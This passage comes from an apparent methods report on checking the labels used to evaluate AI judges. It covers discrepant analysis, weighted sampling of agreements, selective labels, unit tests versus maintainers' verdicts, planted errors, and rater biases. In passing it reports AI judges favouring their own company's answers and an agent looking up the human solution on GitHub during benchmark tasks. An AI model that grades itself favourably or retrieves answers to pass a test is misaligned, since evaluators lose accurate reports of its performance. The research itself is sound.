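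The sample cannot show how reliable GPT-4o is, because GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed on all 537 cases, about 15 from each topic. The reviewer could not agree with both of them on any case, which keeps both kappas low. Nobody relabelled the cases where GPT-4o and the assessor had agreed.

The disputes show which side the reviewer agreed with more often, and by roughly how much. On the topics labelled from scratch, 44% of cases were disputes, and the reviewer matched GPT-4o in 51% of the sampled ones and the assessor in 31%. If the sample represents all disputes, GPT-4o's overall match rate with the reviewer is about 9 points higher than the assessors', because cases where the two agreed add equally to both rates. But GPT-4o's match rate itself depends on how often the reviewer would have confirmed those agreements. It would be 78% if the reviewer had confirmed all of them and 67% if the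 reviewer had confirmed four in five.

Even the 9 points may partly reflect different standards. The reviewer chose "full support" for half of the sampled cases, while the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47% of them. A lenient reviewer will tend to side with a lenient judge, regardless of who reads more carefully.

Asking another AI model to settle the disputes would have favoured GPT-4o more. Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 relabel the sample. On the topics labelled from scratch, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors.

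Some teams recheck labels that a model agrees with as well as ones it disputes. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) relabelled short sentences from the language-learning company Duolingo for what they reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a child. They chose about two sentences where a model disagreed with the old label for every one where it agreed. The annotators gave their labels before seeing any model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where a model still disagreed with the annotator, but kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This rule guards against deferring to the model, but it also keeps some human mistakes.

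On the relabelled test sentences, the best of four models reached an F1 of 0.44 for "child". When Gao and colleagues added the other test sentences with their old labels, F1 rose above 0.7. Part of the rise comes from an easier mix of sentences, since the relabelled ones were chosen to be difficult, and Gao and colleagues describe them as a challenging benchmark rather than an unbiased one. Part could also come from mistakes in the old labels that the models repeat, since nobody had rechecked those labels under the new guidelines.

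### Errors among the items a model passes over

Teams also use models to search existing datasets for wrong labels, and people check only what the model flags. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten datasets, including ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their algorithm flagged 5,440 of 50,000 ImageNet images because a classifier's predictions conflicted with the label. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged image, and fewer than three supported the original label on 2,916 of them, which suggested an overall error rate of about 6%.

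Northcutt and colleagues then had experts review one flagged and one unflagged image from almost every ImageNet category, whereas discrepant analysis omits the unflagged items. The experts found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because 89% of all images were unflagged, errors among them add about 14 percentage points to the overall error rate, and the team raised its estimate for ImageNet to about 20%. Checking only the flagged images had missed more than two thirds of the errors.

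Their definition of an error is broad enough to include images where both the original label and an alternative apply. The experts thought this was true of 9% of the unflagged images. Without such cases, the error rates are about 28% for flagged images and 7% for unflagged ones, or roughly 9% overall. The unflagged images would still contain about two thirds of the errors.

The choice of images can also affect comparisons between models. On the images where crowdworkers preferred the algorithm's suggested label to the original, the small classifier ResNet-18 rose from last place among 34 models to first, while the much larger NASNet fell from first to 29th. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that larger models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. But the suggested labels came from ResNet-50, so this selection of images favours ResNet-50, which came second, and probably closely related models.

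Filtering hides the judge's mistakes more completely. On some TREC topics, assessors never saw the passages that the judge had discarded as irrelevant. On topics assessed from scratch, the assessors sometimes disagreed with the judge about passages that it considered irrelevant. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a query about cancer rates on "the east coast" for which an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. The judge had marked the passage irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agree with the judge.

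The averages suggest that the filter removed few passages that assessors would have accepted. On the topics they assessed in full, assessors found 47% of passages at least related to the query. On the filtered topics, the passages they accepted made up 45% of the original set. However, these were different topics, and if the filtered topics had a higher share of related passages to begin with, the filter could have removed more of them than this comparison suggests.

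### Checking a share of the agreements

The remedy is to also send the reviewer some of the agreements. The FDA accepts a design that applies the reference standard to all disputes and a random sample of agreements, provided the analysis adjusts for the unequal sampling.

Take the example with shared errors, in which the judge and the annotators disagree on 176 answers and agree on 824. The reviewer labels all 176 disputes and a random quarter of the agreements, or 206 answers. She finds that the judge was right in 43 of the disputes and in 192 of the sampled agreements, and that both labels were wrong in the other 14. Each sampled agreement stands for four, so

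judge's accuracy = (43 + 4 × 192) / 1,000 = 81.1%

If the errors were independent, she would see 252 disputes and 187 agreements, and might find 5 shared mistakes in the agreements. The estimate would be (81 + 4 × 182) / 1,000, or 80.9%. Both estimates are close to the true 81%, and the team didn't need to know in advance how many errors the judge shared. Sampling the agreements adds a margin of error of about 2.5 points in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

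The weights are essential because the sample heavily over-represents disputes. Without them, the team with shared errors would divide the judge's 235 correct labels by the 382 answers reviewed and report an accuracy of 62%.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, use this kind of weighting to limit the errors in a dataset labelled mostly by AI. An expert labels a random sample, and each AI mistake found is weighted by 1 divided by the probability that the expert would label that item. This gives the right error rate on average as long as no item's probability is zero. The researchers then calculate an upper limit on the errors and send the expert every item on which the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so that the finished dataset very probably stays below a chosen error rate. Discrepant analysis does not meet the nonzero-probability condition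 because it never reviews items on which the labels agree, so weighting cannot correct for the omission.

The method also works for filtered pools. On the 29 filtered TREC topics, the judge discarded about 3,400 passages. If assessors labelled 170 of them, a random 5%, and found 17 relevant, the estimated number of relevant passages lost would be 17 × 20 = 340. Assessors accepted about 3,940 of the remaining passages, so the judge's sensitivity would be about 92% by their standard, instead of the 100% that filtering guarantees.

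Shared mistakes could remain even if an audit found none. If all 206 sampled agreements had been right, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among agreements would be about 3/206, or 1.5%, which is about 12 of the 824 agreements.

The reviewer should receive disputed and agreed answers in one shuffled list, with the same instructions for all of them and without either earlier label. If she knew that two annotators had already agreed on an answer, she might check it less carefully. Her labels replace the annotators' as the reference, and the annotators' labels only determine how likely each answer is to be sent to her.

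This removes the dependence that selection creates, but the reviewer may still be misled by the same cues as the judge and the annotator. If she missed half of the 57 mistakes that the judge and annotator share and made no others, the estimate would be about 84% instead of 81%. More time and better sources should reduce that risk. The ImageNet experts looked up unfamiliar categories and spent 67 seconds on each image, while the crowdworkers spent 5, but the experts still initially disagreed with one another on 23% of the images.

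## Labels taken from outcomes, checks and planted facts

Even a careful reviewer has to read the answer, so a team may prefer a reference label that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the item.

Some outcome labels come from later events. If a chatbot forecasts that a parliament will pass a bill, the vote settles whether it was right. If an AI model flags a tumour in a scan, a biopsy can confirm it. Mechanical checks include unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and proof checkers, which verify that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps. A team can also insert an error into a correct text, or use an answer key that an instructor wrote before any chatbot saw the question.

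These labels don't come from someone who could copy the judge's verdict, so exposure to the verdict can't bias them. Cues that could sway both a human labeler and the judge don't affect them either. For example, a confident tone may persuade a reader that a bill will pass, but it doesn't change the vote. However, people still decide which patients get a biopsy, which inputs a test covers and what kinds of errors to plant, and these decisions can make the labels depend on the judge's errors again.

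### Later events

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used outcomes to check doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. Their data cover 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital from 2010 to 2015. Doctors sent about 3% of these patients for a stress test or for catheterization, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage. The researchers counted a test as useful if the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, rather than asking other doctors which tests were sensible. Of the tested patients, 14.6% received one of these treatments in that time.

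They then trained a model to predict this outcome from what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. They took tested patients who were not in its training data and sorted them into tenths by predicted risk. In the lowest tenth, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest. At a common limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, 62% of the tests were not worth their cost. Doctors seemed to give too much weight to chest pain, the symptom that best fits the stereotype of a heart attack. A panel of other doctors might well have approved the same tests for the same reason.

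Some outcomes measure a whole system but not its individual outputs. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* reports an A/B test of three versions of a shopping search engine, which a team had already ranked using 100 human labels and 8,400 judge labels. The test confirmed the ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is modest evidence for the method, because a random guess would put three versions in the right order one time in six. Sales figures also can't replace the 100 human labels, because they don't show whether a single search result was relevant.

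### Outcomes seen only for chosen items

The hospital knows the test result only for the 3% of patients whom doctors chose to test. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of a defendant awaiting trial, who can fail to appear in court only if the court has released him. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

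Even when every outcome label is correct, human error gets back in if people's decisions determine which items get a label. Suppose the 1,000 items in the running example are patches (changes to a computer program), and 600 of them work. Human reviewers decide which patches to merge, and their error rates and the judge's are the same as before. Every fault in a merged patch shows up within a year, but nobody learns whether a rejected patch would have worked. The reviewers merge 540 working patches and 40 faulty ones, and the team measures the judge on those 580.

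| | Independent errors | Shared errors | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's apparent sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Judge's apparent specificity | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Judge's apparent accuracy | 84% | 84% | 81% |

If the errors are independent, both measured error rates are correct, and only the accuracy is wrong, because working patches are more common among the merged ones. If the errors are shared, most of the 40 faulty patches look sound to both people and the judge, and the judge accepts 30 of them, so its specificity appears to be 0.25. The accuracy is 84% in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the problem. If the team used the two measured rates and the judge's 61% acceptance rate in the Rogan-Gladen formula, it would get an accuracy of about −105%.

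Without further assumptions, the team can only give a range for the share of patches that work. It knows that 540 work, and anywhere from none to all of the 420 rejected patches could work too, so the share lies between 54% and 96%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for comparing algorithms with human decisions. It obtains exact values only under two assumptions. The first is that, among items with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome. The second, which discrepant analysis violates, is that every kind of item has some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because the cases that people find easy to turn down never receive an outcome.

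Where mistakes do little harm, the team can create the missing outcomes by running a random tenth of the rejected patches, 42 in all, in a test environment. About 6 would work, and since each stands for ten, the estimate would be 540 + 60 = 600 working patches. Doctors can't ethically assign invasive tests at random, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for variation that was close to random. Some hospital shifts test more patients than others, and patients don't choose their shift. Among patients with a high predicted risk, arriving during a higher-testing shift reduced deaths over the next year by 34.7%. Among patients as a whole, extra testing made no measurable difference.

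They also show why a team shouldn't simply fill in missing outcomes with a model's predictions. In the data they had set aside, doctors' tests had found 266 blockages. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied another 2,738 among untested high-risk patients, which is implausibly many. The doctors had information the model lacked, such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers gave a model the available ECGs, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one.

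Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used a second outcome to judge the decisions not to test, which was whether the patient had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% of untested patients did, although common clinical rules recommend considering a test at a risk of 2%. The true rate may be higher because, apart from deaths, the records include only events for which the patient came back to the same group of hospitals.

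### When selection reverses a result

Selection can also make a useless or harmful model look good. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on catheterized patients to predict from an ECG whether doctors would then open or bypass a blocked artery. They measured how often a model ranked a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterized patients. Among untested patients, where the outcome was a serious heart event within 30 days, they scored 0.38 to 0.48.

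Some heart disease doesn't show up on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG has the invasive test only if something else alarmed the doctor, such as severe symptoms. Tested patients with a normal ECG therefore often have heart disease that the ECG missed.

The testing rule in the researchers' simulation shows how strong this effect can be. At the most normal ECG, doctors test 81.5% of patients with hidden disease and 13.5% of the others. At the most abnormal ECG, they test 90% of both. Suppose that 10% of patients have hidden disease whatever their ECG looks like. Then

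odds of hidden disease among tested patients with a normal ECG = (0.10/0.90) × (0.815/0.135) ≈ 0.67

or about 40%, while the same calculation for untested patients gives 2%. In the simulation, 5% of patients without hidden disease have a visible form of it if their ECG is the most normal, and 35% if it is the most abnormal. The total risks are then:

| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
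| Tested patients | 43% | 42% |
| Untested patients | 7% | 42% |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that the ECG hardly matters, and with more hidden disease it would learn to treat a normal ECG as a bad sign. Checking the model on tested patients alone would not reveal the error, because the pattern it learned holds among them.

The real comparison used different outcomes for the two groups, which could account for some of the drop but probably not all of it. Schubert and colleagues also trained models only on kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG. Those models scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the untested patients, with the same 30-day events as the outcome. However, they were trained on another hospital's data, so the comparison isn't exact.

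### Outcomes that the prediction changes

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome that would have been used to check it. If a judge correctly warns that 100 patches will crash and engineers repair 80 of them before release, only 20 will crash. A team that checks the warnings by counting crashes would wrongly conclude that 80 were false alarms, and each additional repair would make the judge appear less accurate.

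Treatment has the same effect in medicine, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer count heart events only among patients who were neither tested nor treated. Their other outcome has the opposite weakness because it counts a test as useful if a stent or surgery followed. Surgeons who operate too readily would therefore make the tests look more useful than they are. This bias would lead the researchers to undercount useless tests, so it doesn't undermine their finding that many were useless.

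A team can prevent the problem by sealing the judge's verdicts until the outcomes are in, if it doesn't need to act on them sooner. Sealing also stops people from adjusting predictions afterwards. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, makes sealing a central rule of a method for grading research questions that AI systems propose. A system sees only astronomy papers published before a cutoff date. Its questions are then fixed and checked against later papers to see whether astronomers went on to answer them.

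Even sealed verdicts can depend on the outcome if the outcome is old. A language model may have been trained on the later papers, in which case its success reflects recall and is little evidence of foresight. The same problem arises when a team tests a judge on elections or court cases from before the end of its training data. To avoid this, Mao fixed a set of 200 questions from four systems in August 2026, to be scored on papers from 2027 to 2030.

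### Passed tests and maintainers' verdicts

Unit tests return a result at once and work on any patch, so selection after the fact and feedback are not much of a concern. But they cover only what their author thought to test. For example, if the tests for a function that splits full names into first names and surnames contain only two-word names, a patch can mangle "María del Carmen Ruiz" and still pass every test. A judge that checks the code only against two-word names approves the patch too, and a team that uses the tests as its reference counts this as a correct approval.

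The research group METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with the opinions of four maintainers, who decide what goes into their software projects. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests for the solution. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

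After allowing for that 68%, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Averaged over five AI models, the test score was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' score. Many rejected patches broke only the project's style rules. Others failed to solve the problem or damaged other parts of the program, which the tests should have caught.

METR makes the allowance by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises 34% to 50%. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, which assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the corrected figure would be (0.34 − 0.10)/0.58, or 41%, and the gap between tests and maintainers would be wider.

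The maintainers' labels were also not fully blind. METR told them that the patches had passed the tests, because they could not run the project's usual checks on such old code. If knowing this affected their decisions, it probably made them more lenient, which again suggests that the real gap is no smaller than the measured one.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), separates whether a patch works from whether a project can use it. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches. They found that all 11 patches that had failed the tests lacked some core function, as did 1 of the 4 that had passed, so the tests and the staff agreed about function on 14 of the 15. But none of the 15 was ready to merge, and even those that passed the tests needed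 an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average, mostly because they lacked tests of their own or proper documentation.

The numbers are small, and the staff knew they were reading an AI's work, but the results suggest that tests are a fairly good reference for a judge that decides whether code works and a bad one for a judge that decides whether code is fit to merge. A judge that accepted exactly the patches that pass the tests would make no errors when scored against the tests, but about half of its approvals would be wrong by the maintainers' standard in the larger study.

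Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI explains in a review of coding benchmarks that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may fail a different solution that is just as good. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true share of problems with a wrongly rejected patch could still be as high as 19%.

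Over-strict tests cause differential error because they favour whichever system solves problems the way the original programmer did. A system that has seen the original solution therefore has an advantage. In the 2025 comparison, the agent several times found the human solution on GitHub, where the projects publish their code, and METR discarded those attempts.

Proof checkers avoid the problem of untested inputs, but the formal statement may still differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. An AI judge comparing the two statements can overlook a missing condition, and so can a person who skims them.

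### Planted errors

Planting errors lets a team measure how well a judge finds mistakes in material that has no tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had an AI model insert 357 errors into 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. Each paper has one clean copy and three altered ones. An altered copy normally contains a wrong citation, a wrong number, a mathematical error and a more general error such as a contradiction, and the errors vary in severity. Twelve AI systems then reviewed the copies. The best found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and the worst found almost none.

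Someone still has to decide whether a review mentions a planted error, but a list of the planted errors makes this little more than a matter of checking the review against the list. The researchers gave the task and the list to a panel of three AI judges, whose verdicts correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93. When the judges had to decide whether complaints about the clean copies were justified, a task for which no list exists, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58.

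To check the panel, one of the researchers made every decision for one randomly chosen astrophysics paper himself, without seeing the panel's verdicts or knowing which system had written which review. He and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, or 96.2%. In all five disagreements, the panel gave a system credit for finding an error and he did not. The systems found 34.8% of the errors in that paper by the panel's count and 31.1% by his.

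If the annotator was right in all five disagreements, the panel missed no detections and gave undeserved credit in 5 of 91 cases, or 5.5%. Because these mistakes all go in one direction, they don't average out, and they matter more for weak systems. The Rogan-Gladen formula would lower a detection rate of 71% to 69%, but a rate of 12% to 7%. For a reviewer that the panel credited with 1% of the errors, the formula gives a negative rate, so the panel probably gave undeserved credit to some systems more often than to others. Perhaps it credits plausible near misses, which a very weak system seldom produces. One annotator and one paper are too little evidence to settle this, and even if each direction were equally likely, five disagreements would all go the same way about one time in sixteen.

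A more serious concern is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Most of the insertions change one passage and leave the rest of the paper unchanged. In one abstract, for example, the model changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140, while the text and a table still listed 14. A careful reader can find this error without knowing any astronomy by comparing the abstract with the text or the table. An author who had miscounted would probably have written the same wrong number everywhere.

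The detection rates are consistent with this concern. On the astrophysics papers, the more capable systems found 54% to 72% of the numerical errors, depending on severity, but only 9% to 24% of the citation errors, which a reader can often recognise only by opening the cited paper. A judge's success on planted errors therefore probably overstates how many natural errors it finds, though nobody has measured by how much here.

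Whoever plants the errors can also misjudge how hard they are to find. In the machine-learning papers, the systems found 71% of the general errors labelled "subtle" but only 45% of those labelled "clear". The subtle ones were mostly typos and similar slips, which language models notice easily. An AI that writes the errors might also choose ones that AI models can easily find. There is no obvious sign of this in the audit. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted all the machine-learning errors but found only 11% of them when given a one-sentence instruction to review the paper.

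Planting errors provides known labels only for the altered passages. The original papers contain natural mistakes that nobody has listed, so when a system criticises an unaltered passage, it may be right. Zubeldia and colleagues can therefore measure how many planted errors a reviewer misses much more reliably than how often it raises a false alarm. Similarly, a team that plants errors in chatbot answers to test its own annotators learns how often they accept known errors, but it needs answers verified in some other way to learn how often they reject correct ones.

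### Answer keys and documents the judge cannot see

An answer key best keeps reference labels independent of a judge's errors when its author hasn't seen the answers being graded and the judge hasn't been given the key. The business-school benchmark by Patel and colleagues meets the first condition, because instructors wrote the solutions for teaching. Publishers license such cases, so the solutions are less likely to be in a model's training data. The benchmark gives its judge the key, which is reasonable for grading chatbots, but a team testing how well a judge grades without a key would have to withhold it.

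A key also doesn't determine how to score answers. The same answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded with the same key, satisfied 88% of the points on the instructors' lists but satisfied every point for only 50% of the questions.

Giving the annotator a document that the judge lacks works in a similar way, but it helps only if the document contains something the annotator doesn't already know. If a paper misquotes a source, a judge and an annotator who read only the paper will both find the sentence plausible, while an annotator with the source open can see the mistake. In the audit of AI reviewers, a system that had to retrieve and read every source it checked found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, where the models apparently knew much of the literature already, it found 53% and the best other system found 60%.

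### Independent labels for the wrong quality

An outcome label can be free of the judge's errors and still not measure what researchers want to know. Research on knee arthritis shows both the benefit and the risk of using such labels. Radiologists grade the condition from X-rays on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Among 4,172 American patients with or at risk of the disease, Black patients reported more pain than others, by 10.6 points on a standard scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by only 9%, which suggested that most of the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

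Researchers then trained a neural network to predict the patients' own reports of pain from the X-rays. Among patients new to the network, its severity score reduced the gap by 43%, to 6.1 points. The X-rays evidently contained signs of damage that the radiologists' scale leaves out. A judge trained on radiologists' grades would have missed the same signs, yet its results would have looked excellent when checked against radiologists. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the study as a new use of algorithms, to remedy an existing disparity rather than only avoid creating a new one.

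However, pain is not the same as joint damage. The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain and the radiologists' grade explained 10%, so most of the variation had causes that neither captured. Pain reports were good enough to show that the old scale missed something about a group of patients, but they would often be wrong as a label for how badly one patient's knee is damaged.

Medical costs are a well-known example of a label that fails for a whole group. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* reports that algorithms that allocate care based on costs may put Black patients at a disadvantage. Patients who have trouble getting treatment cost less than equally ill patients who don't, so they look healthier than they are. Costs don't depend on an annotator's opinion, but their error as a label still differs between groups. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting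 transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that every kind of label can be biased, including instrument readings, because instruments may work better for some groups than for others.

Labels taken from online shopping have a milder version of the problem. Customers may buy a less relevant product because it is cheaper, or click on a result because its title is attractive. The same title might also influence an AI judge, in which case the click labels and the judge's ratings would share a bias.

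In Mao's study, the choice of outcome changes which method looks good. Later papers took up 96% of the questions a language model produced from a plain prompt, against 73% of those a program filled in from random templates. But astronomers later answered only 15% of the language model's questions, hardly more than the 11% for the templates. For methods that started from patterns in the published evidence, the share answered reached 39%. A language model that proposes fashionable topics would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Mao acknowledges that neither measure shows whether a question was worth asking, because a good question may go unanswered for lack of a telescope.

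Deciding from later papers what became of the questions also takes judgement. Two people who did this independently and blind agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while leading AI models agreed with one another at 0.60. When an outcome needs this much interpretation, its label is a matter of opinion, and the earlier concerns about shared cues apply to it too.

A team can't detect a biased outcome from the data it came from alone because, according to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, observational data don't show whether a difference between groups is real or reflects a biased label. Comparing two outcomes sometimes helps. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared treatments with later heart events, and METR compared tests with maintainers' judgments. If a judge does well by one standard and badly by the other, the team at least knows it has to decide which standard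 it cares about.

### How long outcomes take and how many items have one

The wait depends on the field, and outcomes that arrive quickly often cover few items.

| Label | Wait | Items that have one |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment after a heart test | Up to 10 days | 3% of emergency visits |
| Serious heart event | 30 days | Deaths for all patients, other events only for those who return |
| Unit tests | Minutes | Code for which someone wrote good tests |
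| Later scientific papers | At least 4 years | Any question, but with much interpretation |
| Planted error | None | Only the altered passages |

Mao recommends waiting at least four years for a label. The developers will have replaced the judge many times by then, so a label that slow is useful for testing an evaluation method but not for calibrating a particular judge.

None of these studies estimates what share of AI tasks has a usable outcome, and the figure would depend on what counts as a task. Their materials give some idea of the limits. Patel and colleagues class 276 of the 615 business-school questions (45%) as objective, even though every question comes with a solution. The audit of AI reviewers leaves out whether a paper is new or important, because planted errors could not settle that. For its 2025 comparison, METR had to pick tasks with good tests, and it notes that much ordinary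 code has few.

Tasks with outcomes may also differ from tasks without them. METR suspects that problems with many tests are more clearly defined than most, and developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, so models may be better at those tasks. A judge's error rates on testable code therefore may not hold for code without tests. The team could measure the judge against outcomes where they exist and have specialists label a random sample of the remaining items, but it should report the two sets of error rates separately.

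## Recruiting raters unlike those the judge learned from

Many questions have no outcome, mechanical check or answer key, so someone still has to read the answer. A team can then recruit readers whose mistakes differ from the judge's. The argument for doing so is that an AI judge learns what a good answer looks like from certain people's writing and ratings, and picks up their characteristic mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone. Other people make different mistakes. A pharmacist, for example, notices the wrong dose in a fluent answer that an online contractor approves. The errors in pharmacists' labels should therefore be independent of the judge's errors.

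Some evidence supports each step, but the conclusion is too strong. A well-chosen rater pool can greatly reduce the number of errors that raters share with the judge, but it seldom makes the remaining errors independent, because people with different backgrounds still find many of the same items hard.

### What judges pick up from raters

Developers usually train a model on text first and then on people's ratings. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs that training on ratings passes on a weakness of the raters. Crowdworkers gave higher overall ratings to chatbot answers that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which Meta had trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model when their answers had equal ratings. The researchers, two of whom worked for Cohere, call this evidence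 preliminary because the two models differ in other ways. The evidence also concerns how a model writes, and a model might write assertively without overrating assertive answers when it grades.

Judges also make mistakes that they probably didn't learn from any group of raters. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared AI judges with human labels on seven datasets that use graded scales, and on all seven the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For essays by learners of English, agreement was 0.38 between judges, 0.18 between judges and human labels, and 0.50 between individual raters and their colleagues, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On six of the seven datasets, all three language-model judges gave lower grades on average than the raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions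 that weren't written down for the judges. Almost any group of people who know the conventions would reveal such an error.

Judges can also favour their own writing. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade 5,364 answers written by the same nine models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict, and they also favoured other models from the same company. Human raters have no model or company of their own to favour, so their labels can expose this bias. But if the raters happen to favour GPT-4o's style as much as GPT-4o does, the analysis counts that style as quality.

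### Cues that mislead people and judges

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects how well people find factual errors. They instructed five models to answer in a cautious or an assertive style, then asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and mark answers that contained a factual error. The researchers then checked about 60 answers in each style themselves. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

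| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the opposite order to the researchers. With only 60 answers per style, the researchers' own ranking could be partly chance, but chance can't explain why the crowd found so few errors in the assertive answers. Inattention is also an unlikely explanation, because in a similar task, crowdworkers recruited the same way gave lower ratings more than 97% of the time to replies that belonged to a different question. The crowd found errors in 5.1% of simply worded answers and 4.4% of complicated ones, so complicated language had much less effect than tone.

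A team that used these crowdworkers to compare a cautious chatbot with an assertive one would have a large differential error, whatever its judge did. Hosking and colleagues tested no AI judge, so their study doesn't show whether the judge would share the error. According to Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the 2024 study *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* found that both people and AI judges overlook misinformation and tend to favour certain styles and appeals to authority.

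In another dataset that Rao and Callison-Burch used, a single cue could explain much of the agreement between people and judges. The dataset contains answers written by Reddit users and by ChatGPT to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A rule based only on who wrote the answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time. The best AI judge reached about 72%, and no judge's accuracy differed significantly from the rule's. People and judges may both have been responding to ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT's answers may also have been better, in which case the style was a fair guide to quality.

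### Why comparing a judge with people misses their shared biases

The most systematic comparison of human and AI ratings can't detect cues that affect both equally. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, studied six AI judges on 2,780 graded replies from one benchmark and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two replies. They assume that a judge's underlying score follows the human score, apart from a shift for features such as length:

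judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

If γ is positive, the judge favours the feature more than people do. For length, γ was negative for all six judges on both datasets, so the judges favoured length less than people did. On Chatbot Arena, they also gave more credit for bold text and less for creativity than people did. The judges had similar biases, which Maia Polo and colleagues attribute to similar training.

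However, γ measures only the difference between the judge and the human raters. Suppose each extra paragraph adds 3 points to the human score and 2 to the judge's, regardless of quality. If β is 1, then γ is 2 − 3 = −1. The judge seems biased against length, though it actually favours long replies, just less than people do. If both scores rose by 3 points, γ would be 0 and the analysis would show no bias. This could partly reconcile the result with earlier work that found AI judges overrate long replies, although Maia Polo and colleagues think differences in method explain the conflict.

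Maia Polo and colleagues had in mind studies of preferences, where people's tastes are the right standard. In a study of facts, if a team finds no difference between its judge and its annotators on long answers, it has learned only that length affects both equally.

### Lay users and specialists

Changing the pool should help most when the new raters know something that the judge and the usual annotators don't. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested this in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 questions in each field and collected a reply to each from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then chose the better reply, as did ten specialists in each field (registered dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay users recruited through Prolific.

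| Agreement on the better reply | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 told to act as a specialist, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 told to act as a specialist, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

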